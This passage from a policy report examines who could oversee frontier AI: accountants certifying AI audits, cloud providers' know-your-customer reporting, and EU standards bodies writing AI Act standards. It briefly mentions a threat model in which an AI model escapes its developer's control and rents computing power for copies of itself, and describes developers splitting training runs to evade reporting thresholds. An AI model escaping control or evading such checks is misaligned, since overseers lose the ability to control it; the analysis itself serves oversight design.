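The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813's commission, arguing that seven people could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance and transport to write standards for all of them, while established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. This was a fair criticism of the July version, and the final law has no commission. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that developers would face incompatible rules in different states, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

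### Whether accountants can judge a dangerous model

Accountants say their advantage is accountability. A CPA who signs a dishonest report can lose the licence to practise. This puts part of the penalty on the person who signs, which addresses one of the weaknesses in the Enron case. Most specialist AI evaluators have no such licence, although a scandal also badly hurts a small firm with one line of business.

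Supervision of CPAs is weaker outside the audits of listed companies. Members of the profession carry out the three-yearly review that the AICPA describes. Congress replaced a similar arrangement for listed companies with PCAOB inspections after Enron, but PCAOB inspectors examine financial audits, not reports on AI. A law that applies the CPA framework to AI therefore adopts the profession's code of conduct without the inspections that Congress thought necessary for audits of listed companies.

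Liability offers limited protection because a client can sue a careless accountant, but other people often can't. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, though people the auditor specifically meant to influence can sue over careless misstatements. That case concerned investors' financial losses, and a court might treat deaths differently. Neither of California's new laws settles the question, and neither adopts anything like Partnoy's proposal that a gatekeeper pay a fixed share of the damages.

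Critics usually object that accountants can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The AICPA answers that accountants hire specialists. They use actuaries to check pension liabilities, and they work with computer scientists on SOC 2 reports, which cover a company's security controls. But people who test models for biological risk don't yet have their own qualifications or largely settled methods, as actuaries do, so an accountant would struggle to choose a good tester or notice poor work.

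The AICPA's own standards also allow an accountant to give an opinion only if there are suitable criteria, which must be relevant, free from bias, complete and capable of "reasonably consistent measurements". Two skilled teams could test the same model for a week, and only one might find a way to make it explain how to produce a toxin. Until evaluators can measure such dangers more consistently, a CPA following the standards should refuse to certify that a model is safe. The CPA could still certify that a developer followed a particular written procedure.

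That narrower job is still useful. If a framework forbids release until two outside biologists have tested the model and a named executive has approved the results, an accountant can check that the biologists tested the version that went on sale, that the executive signed before the release, and that nobody left a bad result out of the final report. A biologist who tests a model might never find out that the developer changed it afterwards. A similar check of purchasing records might have exposed the PIP implant fraud.

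The requirement that criteria be complete could also help. If a framework ignored biological weapons, an auditor would have grounds to reject it as a basis for an opinion. But the auditor would have to notice the omission and be willing to upset a client over it. A sensible law would probably require accountants to check records and controls and specialists to test the model. It would also let the specialists report under their own names, so that an accounting firm could not soften their findings.

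### Audit income and catastrophe prevention

Accountants and the public share several interests. Both benefit if a law gives auditors full access to a developer's records, since a firm that signs without seeing the evidence risks its reputation. They also benefit from keeping out certifiers who will approve anything for a low fee. CalCPA's demand for comparable standards would limit the kind of competition that seems to have made New York's garages lenient. A large accounting firm also has its reputation with other clients to protect.

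Audit firms, however, have much more to gain financially from a standard that suits ordinary businesses. If six frontier developers each paid $5 million a year for an audit, the market would be worth $30 million. If 10,000 hospitals, banks and employers each paid $50,000 for a check on the AI they use, it would be worth $500 million. A review of internal controls suits these businesses well. Such reviews may prevent much everyday harm, but they would do less to prevent harm from a frontier model with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

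An audit firm also earns its fee whether or not its report leads a developer to delay a model. Strict liability would tie its income more closely to the outcome, as would the rule deleted from SB 813 that put a certifier's status at risk after serious harm. Neither the AICPA's letter nor CalCPA's paper proposes such measures or Gujarat's rules on assignment, payment and re-checks. The Gujarat rules would take away a firm's control over its client relationships, which make up much of an accounting practice's value.

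## The policy record of cloud providers

Cloud providers can switch off the machines that AI systems run on, a more direct power than an auditor's ability to withhold a signature. In 2023 Microsoft, one of the largest providers, volunteered for part of the gatekeeper's role. A year later Microsoft, Amazon and their trade associations objected to much of the US government's first attempt to assign that role to cloud providers.

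*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing power makes a good checkpoint because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, which an outsider can detect, count and deny access to. Algorithms and datasets are harder to control because anyone can copy them without leaving much trace. Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the $180 billion that customers spent each year on rented computing infrastructure.

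### A large training run as the provider sees it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million.

The number of chip-hours needed depends on how efficiently the chips run. Heim and colleagues assume each chip does roughly half as much useful work, so their example uses 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours.

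A provider can't overlook such a customer. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, orders far smaller than this usually go through a sales team, and the customer has to book scarce chips in advance. But the customer is hard to refuse, because the provider would lose $139 million for a month's work and might leave 100,000 chips idle.

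Heim and colleagues describe four capacities in which providers could help to regulate AI:

| Capacity | What the provider does | How well it worked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Well against opportunists, poorly against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeping | Stores data on customers and their use of chips | Already routine, mostly for billing |
| Verification | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how large it is | Probably feasible for very large jobs |
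| Enforcement | Limits or cuts off computing power | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for one dangerous model |

Verification is the hardest to judge. A provider can often recognise training without reading the customer's code, because a training run keeps many chips steadily busy, produces regular traffic between them and exchanges little data with the internet. In laboratory studies, software using such signals identified the type of AI job with up to 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. If a provider ran 10,000 large jobs a year and 20 of them were reportable, software that was wrong 5% of the time would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 499 others, and the provider would have to ask those customers what they were doing.

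A provider can measure the size of a training run, but it can't tell whether the developer tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons, or whether the model failed the test. Some chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove which test it ran without revealing the model, but as of 2024, nobody had fully validated this method for commercial use.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

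Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on laws that require banks to verify customers and report suspicious transactions. It would apply only above a threshold of computing power, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

A customer above the threshold would have to name its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it) and state what it wanted the computing power for. The provider would check these details against government registries, watch for changes in use, keep records, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department. The department could order the provider to stop serving customers in violation.

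Most of the suggested risk factors concern foreign links, such as a place on a US sanctions list, senior staff with ties to a country of concern or unexplained funding. One factor, a request for much more computing power than leading models usually need, could also flag a domestic developer. Otherwise, a well-known American company that was careless about safety would pass the checks. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could later use the same checks to enforce safety rules, if the government made such rules compulsory.

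They also cite banking as a warning. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and some customers responded by splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring.

### Split runs and private data centres

An AI developer could use the same trick. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and a developer split a run of that size equally among three providers, each would see about 33% of the threshold and none would get a warning. The developer could train on one provider's chips for ten days, then move the unfinished model to the next provider and continue.

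Heim and colleagues think splitting a training run among providers would become impractical for much larger models. A run of 10^27 operations would need more than ten providers to keep each below the threshold, and few companies can supply that much computing power. A provider could also monitor how fast a customer is computing instead of waiting for the total, since 100,000 chips working together are noticeable on the first day. The most reliable remedy is for providers to compare records, but competitors who share customer data may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what sharing it would allow.

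Oversight is harder when a developer owns its data centres, because there is no separate provider to file a report. Google trains its models on its own chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, the number in the example above. Both papers would extend oversight to such companies. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct government inspections, since a company that checks itself has a reason to report nothing wrong.

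### Microsoft's blueprint of 2023

Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, made the most ambitious proposal of any large provider. It endorsed a call by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a licence to develop the most capable models, and proposed a second licence for the data centres that run them.

To get the second licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly compliance with export controls. In sensitive cases it would have to know who was using the model. Microsoft suggested that operators report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, so that a regulator could investigate. For AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, the operator would have to be able to step in if the developer's safeguards failed.

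This would have made cloud providers full gatekeepers, since a developer without access to a licensed data centre could not lawfully release its model. It would also have suited Microsoft, which could absorb the fixed costs of a licence more easily than small providers and had already built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use. According to the paper, though, smaller operators could qualify, and developers could license their own data centres. Its licensing chapter does not discuss whether a provider should pay for harm done by a model it had agreed to run.

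### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed rules based on two executive orders. The first, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021 after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The second, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, called for reports when foreigners used American clouds to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

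The identity checks would have covered foreign customers of every size. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a provider would have to collect details including beneficial owners, payment details and internet addresses, and keep the records for two years. Providers would also have to police the foreign companies that resell their services. The Commerce Secretary could bar a person or a whole country from American cloud services.

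The reports on AI training were to include the expected computing power, the start and end dates and the customer's cybersecurity practices. Gilbert + Tobin point out that a provider might also have to report a deal to supply a foreign developer with computing time in exchange for shares. The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or to Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

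The Commerce Department received 522 comments on its proposed rule (Akin, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). Amazon's cloud division said the rule would be ineffective and could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure computers of their own (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" but did not reject customer checks altogether (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024).

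Google's position is less clear. In response to the earlier Trump order, Google and Microsoft asked the department to pull back, saying their existing measures against abuse were enough (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*). In 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, opposed the identity programme.

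CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) give the fullest version of the industry's case:

- Providers would have to check every customer, including Americans, to find out which ones were foreign. CCIA argued that this went beyond the emergency law behind the rule, which covers foreign transactions.
- Criminals would use stolen identities, and the market for these would grow.
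- Collecting so much personal data could conflict with European and state privacy laws, and would give hackers a new target. Foreign governments might copy the rule to identify dissidents and journalists.
- The cost would take money from better security measures and might end free services that protect small organisations.

CCIA (2024) and ten other associations added in a joint letter that providers don't know how their customers train or protect their models. They asked the department to handle the AI reports separately and consider limiting them to countries of concern. Smaller companies also objected through the i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized firms. The i2Coalition signed the joint letter and submitted its own *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

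Several of these objections are strong against a rule that covers every account, but much weaker against one aimed at frontier training. A thief can rent a few servers with a stolen credit card, but would struggle to rent 100,000 chips that way. The narrower rule would also be much cheaper. If checking a million ordinary customers cost $20 each, the total would be $20 million, whereas investigating the 20 largest at $50,000 each would cost $1 million. Privacy would also matter less, since nearly all the customers would be companies.

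The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, came closest to accepting a narrow rule. BSA (2024) said customer checks could play an important role if they targeted the most capable models, and suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. But it wanted the customers to file the reports themselves. That makes sense for facts that only the developer knows, such as its security practices. If only developers reported the size of training runs, however, a developer could hide a run by not reporting it, and the regulator would have no independent record from the cloud provider to check.

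BSA also wanted providers to keep identity records for at most 90 days after a customer last used an account, instead of two years. A developer might finish training, close its account and release the model six months later. If the model then caused harm, investigators would find that the provider had deleted the records.

Independent researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) advised the department to start with the identity checks, the part most of the associations wanted to replace. But the researchers shared some of the industry's concerns. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommends a threshold based on computing power, and similar rules in allied countries so that customers couldn't avoid the checks by moving to a foreign provider.

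Large providers opposed the rule even though its fixed costs would have hurt smaller rivals more. They probably did so because their most important rivals for foreign customers were foreign companies that would not have to follow the rule or bear its costs.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed in a copy made in March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has finished it since. Akin, a law firm, had expected a final rule, and Allison and Triolo had thought industry complaints were unlikely to stop it. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The industry's opposition may have slowed the rule, as it had slowed an earlier attempt in 2021, but the change of president probably mattered more.

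Biden's order had also led to a separate proposal in September 2024 that American developers and owners of large computing clusters report quarterly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports instead. Under an annual schedule, a developer that took 29 days to train a model could start selling it months before the report was due.

### Chip exports and the cloud

Export controls give cloud providers different incentives because they determine how many chips providers can buy and where they can put them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent many of the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, arguing that a provider can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. Customer checks therefore give providers a way to keep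 some Chinese business they would lose under a ban.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip exports to most of the world. Large cloud companies from the United States and close allies could apply for a status that let them build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. They had to meet security standards, keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

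The rule favoured large approved providers over smaller and foreign ones, but that did not win them over:

- Microsoft first said that it could comply. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the limits on how many chips could go to countries such as India and Switzerland.
- Oracle attacked the rule before its publication. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.
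- Google told the White House in March 2025 that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers.
- The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, had urged the Biden administration not to issue it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Microsoft was willing to meet the rule's security standards, which a smaller rival might find expensive, but not to accept a cap on its own growth.

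The Commerce Department replaced part of the rule with guidance. Under that guidance, a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer based in China will use rented chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A duty that depends on knowledge can reward providers for asking few questions, as the PIP case showed with product certifiers. Export law reduces this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

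Congress has tried to regulate cloud access more directly. The Associated Press reported in late 2025 that four attempts in about a year had failed, after more than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and trade associations worked on the proposals. Lobbying disclosures list the bills but not the changes that companies want, so they don't show who opposed which proposal. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the department control remote access to restricted chips as it controls exports of the chips.

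Cloud companies were more open about a bill that would help them buy chips. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported it, while Nvidia, which would lose sales, opposed it. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to reveal their location, and the burden would fall first on chipmakers.

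None of these measures depends on whether an American developer's model is safe. They could still reduce catastrophic risk by keeping computing power from hostile groups, and GAIN might have slowed Chinese developers. But GAIN would also have given American developers more chips, with no extra safety conditions.

### BSA's letter against AB 1405

BSA also opposed outside checks on AI in California. On August 14, 2025, it wrote to the state's Senate Appropriations Committee against AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors (BSA, 2025). BSA's members then included Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, but not Amazon or Google, so the letter doesn't represent the whole cloud industry. OpenAI was also a member, as was the audit firm EY, which was preparing to sell AI assurance.

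The letter's main objection was that AI auditing was immature and lacked full standards, enough resources and a framework for auditors' professional conduct. The last complaint is odd, because AB 1405 was meant to supply rules of conduct. BSA was more worried about how the bill would work with another bill, AB 1018, which would have required companies to hire outside auditors for automated systems that make important decisions about people.

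BSA also argued that California was bypassing the international bodies that normally write technical standards. Instead of audits, it recommended risk-management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. These can be useful, but the company decides what to examine and judges the results itself.

Trade associations often take positions that not every member shares. Microsoft's 2023 paper supported testing by outside experts before a highly capable model could get a licence, and OpenAI later backed compulsory audits in Illinois. Still, members can benefit when an association opposes a law that they haven't opposed under their own names.

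### Shares in the customer

In 2024 Heim and colleagues warned that a cloud provider with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong reason to go along with false reports, and such ties have grown since.

| Provider and developer | Investment | Supply of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27%, worth some $135 billion in October 2025 | OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services |
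| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion announced in February 2026, $35 billion of it subject to conditions | $38 billion over seven years, agreed in November 2025 and later expanded |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by November 2024 | Anthropic's main cloud and training partner |
| Google and Anthropic | About 14% in early 2025 | Up to one million of Google's AI chips, announced in October 2025 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud services |

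These figures come from company announcements and, for Google's stake, from court documents reported in the press. They change with new funding rounds. Oracle is exposed in a different way, because OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from it over about five years.

Whether a cloud provider would report a company it partly owns depends on what it has to report. If the law required a notice for every run above 10^26 operations, Microsoft would lose little by sending one about OpenAI, because the notice would not imply wrongdoing and the providers serving OpenAI's rivals would have to send the same. Reporting that OpenAI's safety work was inadequate would be much harder, because Microsoft would have to make a judgement against its own investment and might lack the evidence to do so.

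Microsoft is even less likely to cut off service to OpenAI. If its stake in OpenAI lost a fifth of its value, Microsoft would lose $27 billion, and the $250 billion contract is worth another $75 billion in profit over its life, assuming a 30% margin. OpenAI could also move some of its work to Amazon or Oracle.

A stake this large could also make Microsoft want more safety. If a catastrophe would wipe out the $135 billion, cutting the yearly risk of one from 0.1% to 0.05% would be worth about $68 million a year to Microsoft. That is enough to justify privately pressing OpenAI to adopt the $50 million safety measure in the earlier example.

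There is only modest evidence that cloud providers will slow the release of AI models for safety reasons. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review the safety of new models. In 2024 Microsoft acknowledged to The New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before the board had reviewed the test. In this case, the cloud provider hurried a release that it might have slowed.

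Providers sometimes cut off customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing surveillance data on Palestinians in its cloud. Microsoft relied on the newspaper's investigation because it has no general access to what its customers store. Parler and the Israeli unit both brought in very little revenue compared with OpenAI.

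### Theft, strangers and growth

Security is the area where providers' interests best match the goal of preventing catastrophe. A thief who copies a frontier model could remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons, and the theft would also embarrass the provider and might drive the customer away. Providers therefore already spend heavily on guards, firewalls and encryption. Protection against a determined foreign intelligence service costs much more, and some of the benefit goes to people who are not the provider's customers. Heim and colleagues reasonably suggest that governments set a higher standard than the market would.

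Providers also have good reason to identify unknown customers who want a lot of chips, since they may not pay. Egan and Heim mention a less familiar risk, that an AI model could escape its developer's control and try to rent computing power for copies of itself. Requiring customers to be real companies with real owners would make this harder and lose providers almost no sales. But the threshold would have to be much lower than 10^26 operations to help, because running a few copies of a model takes far less computing power than training it.

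Those interests diverge over growth. A provider earns more when developers train larger models and sell them to more people, and it also benefits from any shares it owns in the developer. It therefore has little reason to want a pause in training, a limit on the number of chips or a regulator that can stop its largest customer. Microsoft proposed such a regulator in 2023, but the industry's later lobbying focused on narrowing providers' duties and removing limits on their sales.

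A law could use cloud providers without relying on them to act against their interests. It could require the developer and the provider to file separate reports on any large training run, and penalise both if the numbers didn't match. The provider could prepare its report from its billing records. If the developer owns the provider, or the provider owns much of the developer, government inspectors would need to check the meters directly.

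## The record of standards bodies and product certifiers

In a 2025 letter to California, BSA argued that the state should leave technical rules to the bodies that normally write them. The European Union had already done so in its AI Act of 2024, which sets out what risky AI systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to two private associations, CEN and CENELEC. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. By October 2026, the two associations had finished one of the standards the law relies on.

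### How a legal duty becomes a technical standard

The Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to bring its risks down to an "acceptable" level, but doesn't say what that level is. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could work out its own answer and defend it to a regulator. It could also follow a harmonised standard, which takes five steps to produce:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests the standard. It first did this for AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised the request in June 2025. A guide by the European Commission lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
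2. Experts write a draft in JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. They join through a national standards body. Commission officials attend but don't draft or vote.
3. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
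5. From then on, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who thinks the system is unlawful has to prove it.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. The Commission can reject a standard that doesn't match the law, but says it otherwise has no power to interfere with the technical content. If the private bodies fail to produce a suitable standard, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications".

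Even a finished standard may not settle how much risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the German standards body DIN of the draft standard on that subject, says that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Legislators left that decision to the standards experts, who have so far left it to each company. There is a sensible reason for this, since no single level would suit both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. But two makers of hiring software could choose very different error rates and both follow the standard.

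### Frontier models and the code of practice

The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, so a frontier model does not count as high-risk just because it is very capable. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit decisions, policing and the safety of power grids, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of the most capable ones to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had still not requested standards for these duties. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

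Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, which appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it addresses catastrophic risk much more directly than anything JTC 21 is writing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

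According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires a developer to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk and for providing assurance about it, and to give those people enough money, staff and computing power. This would help a safety team that wanted to delay a release and had to show it had the authority to do so.

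Only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity, so following the code does not bring one. For catastrophic risks, this may be an advantage at present. If the EU gave legal protection to developers whose models passed an immature test for biological risk, its regulators would find it harder to act against a dangerous model that had passed.

### Who writes the drafts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. For its January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn profiles, posts and conference pages to identify 143 people who appeared to be involved.

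| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. Another four worked for Huawei.

The list is incomplete, because the Commission said more than 200 experts took part. If there were exactly 200, corporations and consultancies could have supplied between 39% and 68% of them, depending on where the missing 57 worked. Relying on LinkedIn may also have skewed the sample, since consultants use it to find clients and civil servants have less reason to use it. However, the Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias.

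The Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part. In written answers to the Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry still supplied most participants, and argued that highly technical work needs industry's input. A year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The results are on a platform closed to outsiders, so it is hard to know how many experts replied or who counted as independent. The membership may also have changed.

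Who does the work and who votes matter more than headcounts. One official on a national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people followed the drafting, but at most five wrote anything. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. An anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and the company co-hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. A head of delegation has to present the national body's agreed position, but can still influence how that body reaches it.

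These accounts come from a campaign group's interviews, many of them anonymous. The few public membership lists give them some support. Two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, and in the Netherlands 30 of 52 members came from industry.

### Unions, consumers and small firms

EU law gives four kinds of interest a right to take part in writing standards, and the Commission funds one organisation for each: the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the consumer group ANEC, the environmental group ECOS and Small Business Standards. These organisations can speak and draft but have no vote.

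The European Commission said in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry into the process that ETUC receives about €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, for work on standards on every subject, not just AI. ETUC's whole grant might pay for two or three full-time specialists. A separate EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, or roughly €7,800 each, which covers some travel but doesn't replace a salary. An expert from one non-profit waited nine months for access to documents.

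These groups nevertheless have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC chairs a group on inclusiveness, which has run since 2023 and publishes a newsletter. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC's experts contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

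Even if corporate representatives held a majority on JTC 21, they lost at least one important argument. Many large technology companies wanted Europe to adopt existing international standards, which their own staff had helped to write. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context".

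### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients, along with the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

The Commission replied that it did not hold this information. Seven of its officials were registered to follow JTC 21, but the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert, so the officials had no official record of whom the drafters worked for.

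The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider, and with them much of the technical knowledge. Losing that knowledge is a fair reason not to ban people with conflicts, but it is a weak reason not to name their employers.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration, according to the case record accompanying the European Commission's reply (2026). The public still can't see who writes the standards, however, and two days later the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around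 development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to make their development more open.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August. In April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews that they would miss the August deadline too and that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission still set the August deadline when it formally revised its request in June.

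A February 2025 review of all the drafts found serious problems. Commission staff thought the requirements had the wrong level of detail and the standards fitted together poorly. The subject was also new to harmonised standards, which had mostly dealt with physical safety. Engineers had never used them to protect people from discrimination.

In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that then did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

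Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that many experts strongly opposed the decision, and some critics thought it broke the bodies' own rules. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the unions, consumer groups and other accredited organisations, and that every draft would still go to the full working group and to public enquiry.

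Skipping the vote puts critics at a disadvantage because the drafters then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a union spotted a gap that let employers ignore a kind of discrimination, the published standard could keep that gap, and still carry the presumption of conformity, until the committee revised it. Relying on a small group of already active experts may also favour companies that can afford to keep people active, though there is no public evidence about who joined the group.

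The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, did go through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal on October 14, which gave it legal effect. The standard covers how a provider organises itself and leaves the technical requirements for the AI system to other standards.

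The standards were still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 JTC 21 documents in development and 18 published, though many of the 18 are reports with no legal role under the Act. The draft on logging reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. Germany's enquiry on the risk management draft ended only on November 11, so that standard was very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* had already reported that some standards were not due until April 2027 and that the Commission was preparing non-binding guidance to fill the gap.

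### Whether anyone gained from the delay

The EU postponed the law partly because the standards were late. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. A provider that expected to spend €3 million a year on compliance could save about €4 million from a 16-month postponement.

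That gives companies a motive for delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. But asking politicians for a pause does not show that companies sabotaged a committee.

The suspicion of sabotage rests on interviews by the Observatory, in which some interviewees thought large technology companies might be slowing JTC 21 on purpose because they preferred international standards. A dispute over one such standard did delay the work on quality management for more than a year. But the companies on one side may have sincerely wanted a single standard for all countries, and the people who resisted them also prolonged the dispute. No document or named witness shows that anyone delayed the drafts in order to delay the law.

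The delay harmed small firms, which had to plan without knowing what the law would require, and certifiers, which had to wait to sell their services. CEN and CENELEC also had strong reason to finish on time, because they may now lose some of their privileged position. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes an October plan to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, clarify when the Commission can use its own specifications, and let other organisations contribute.

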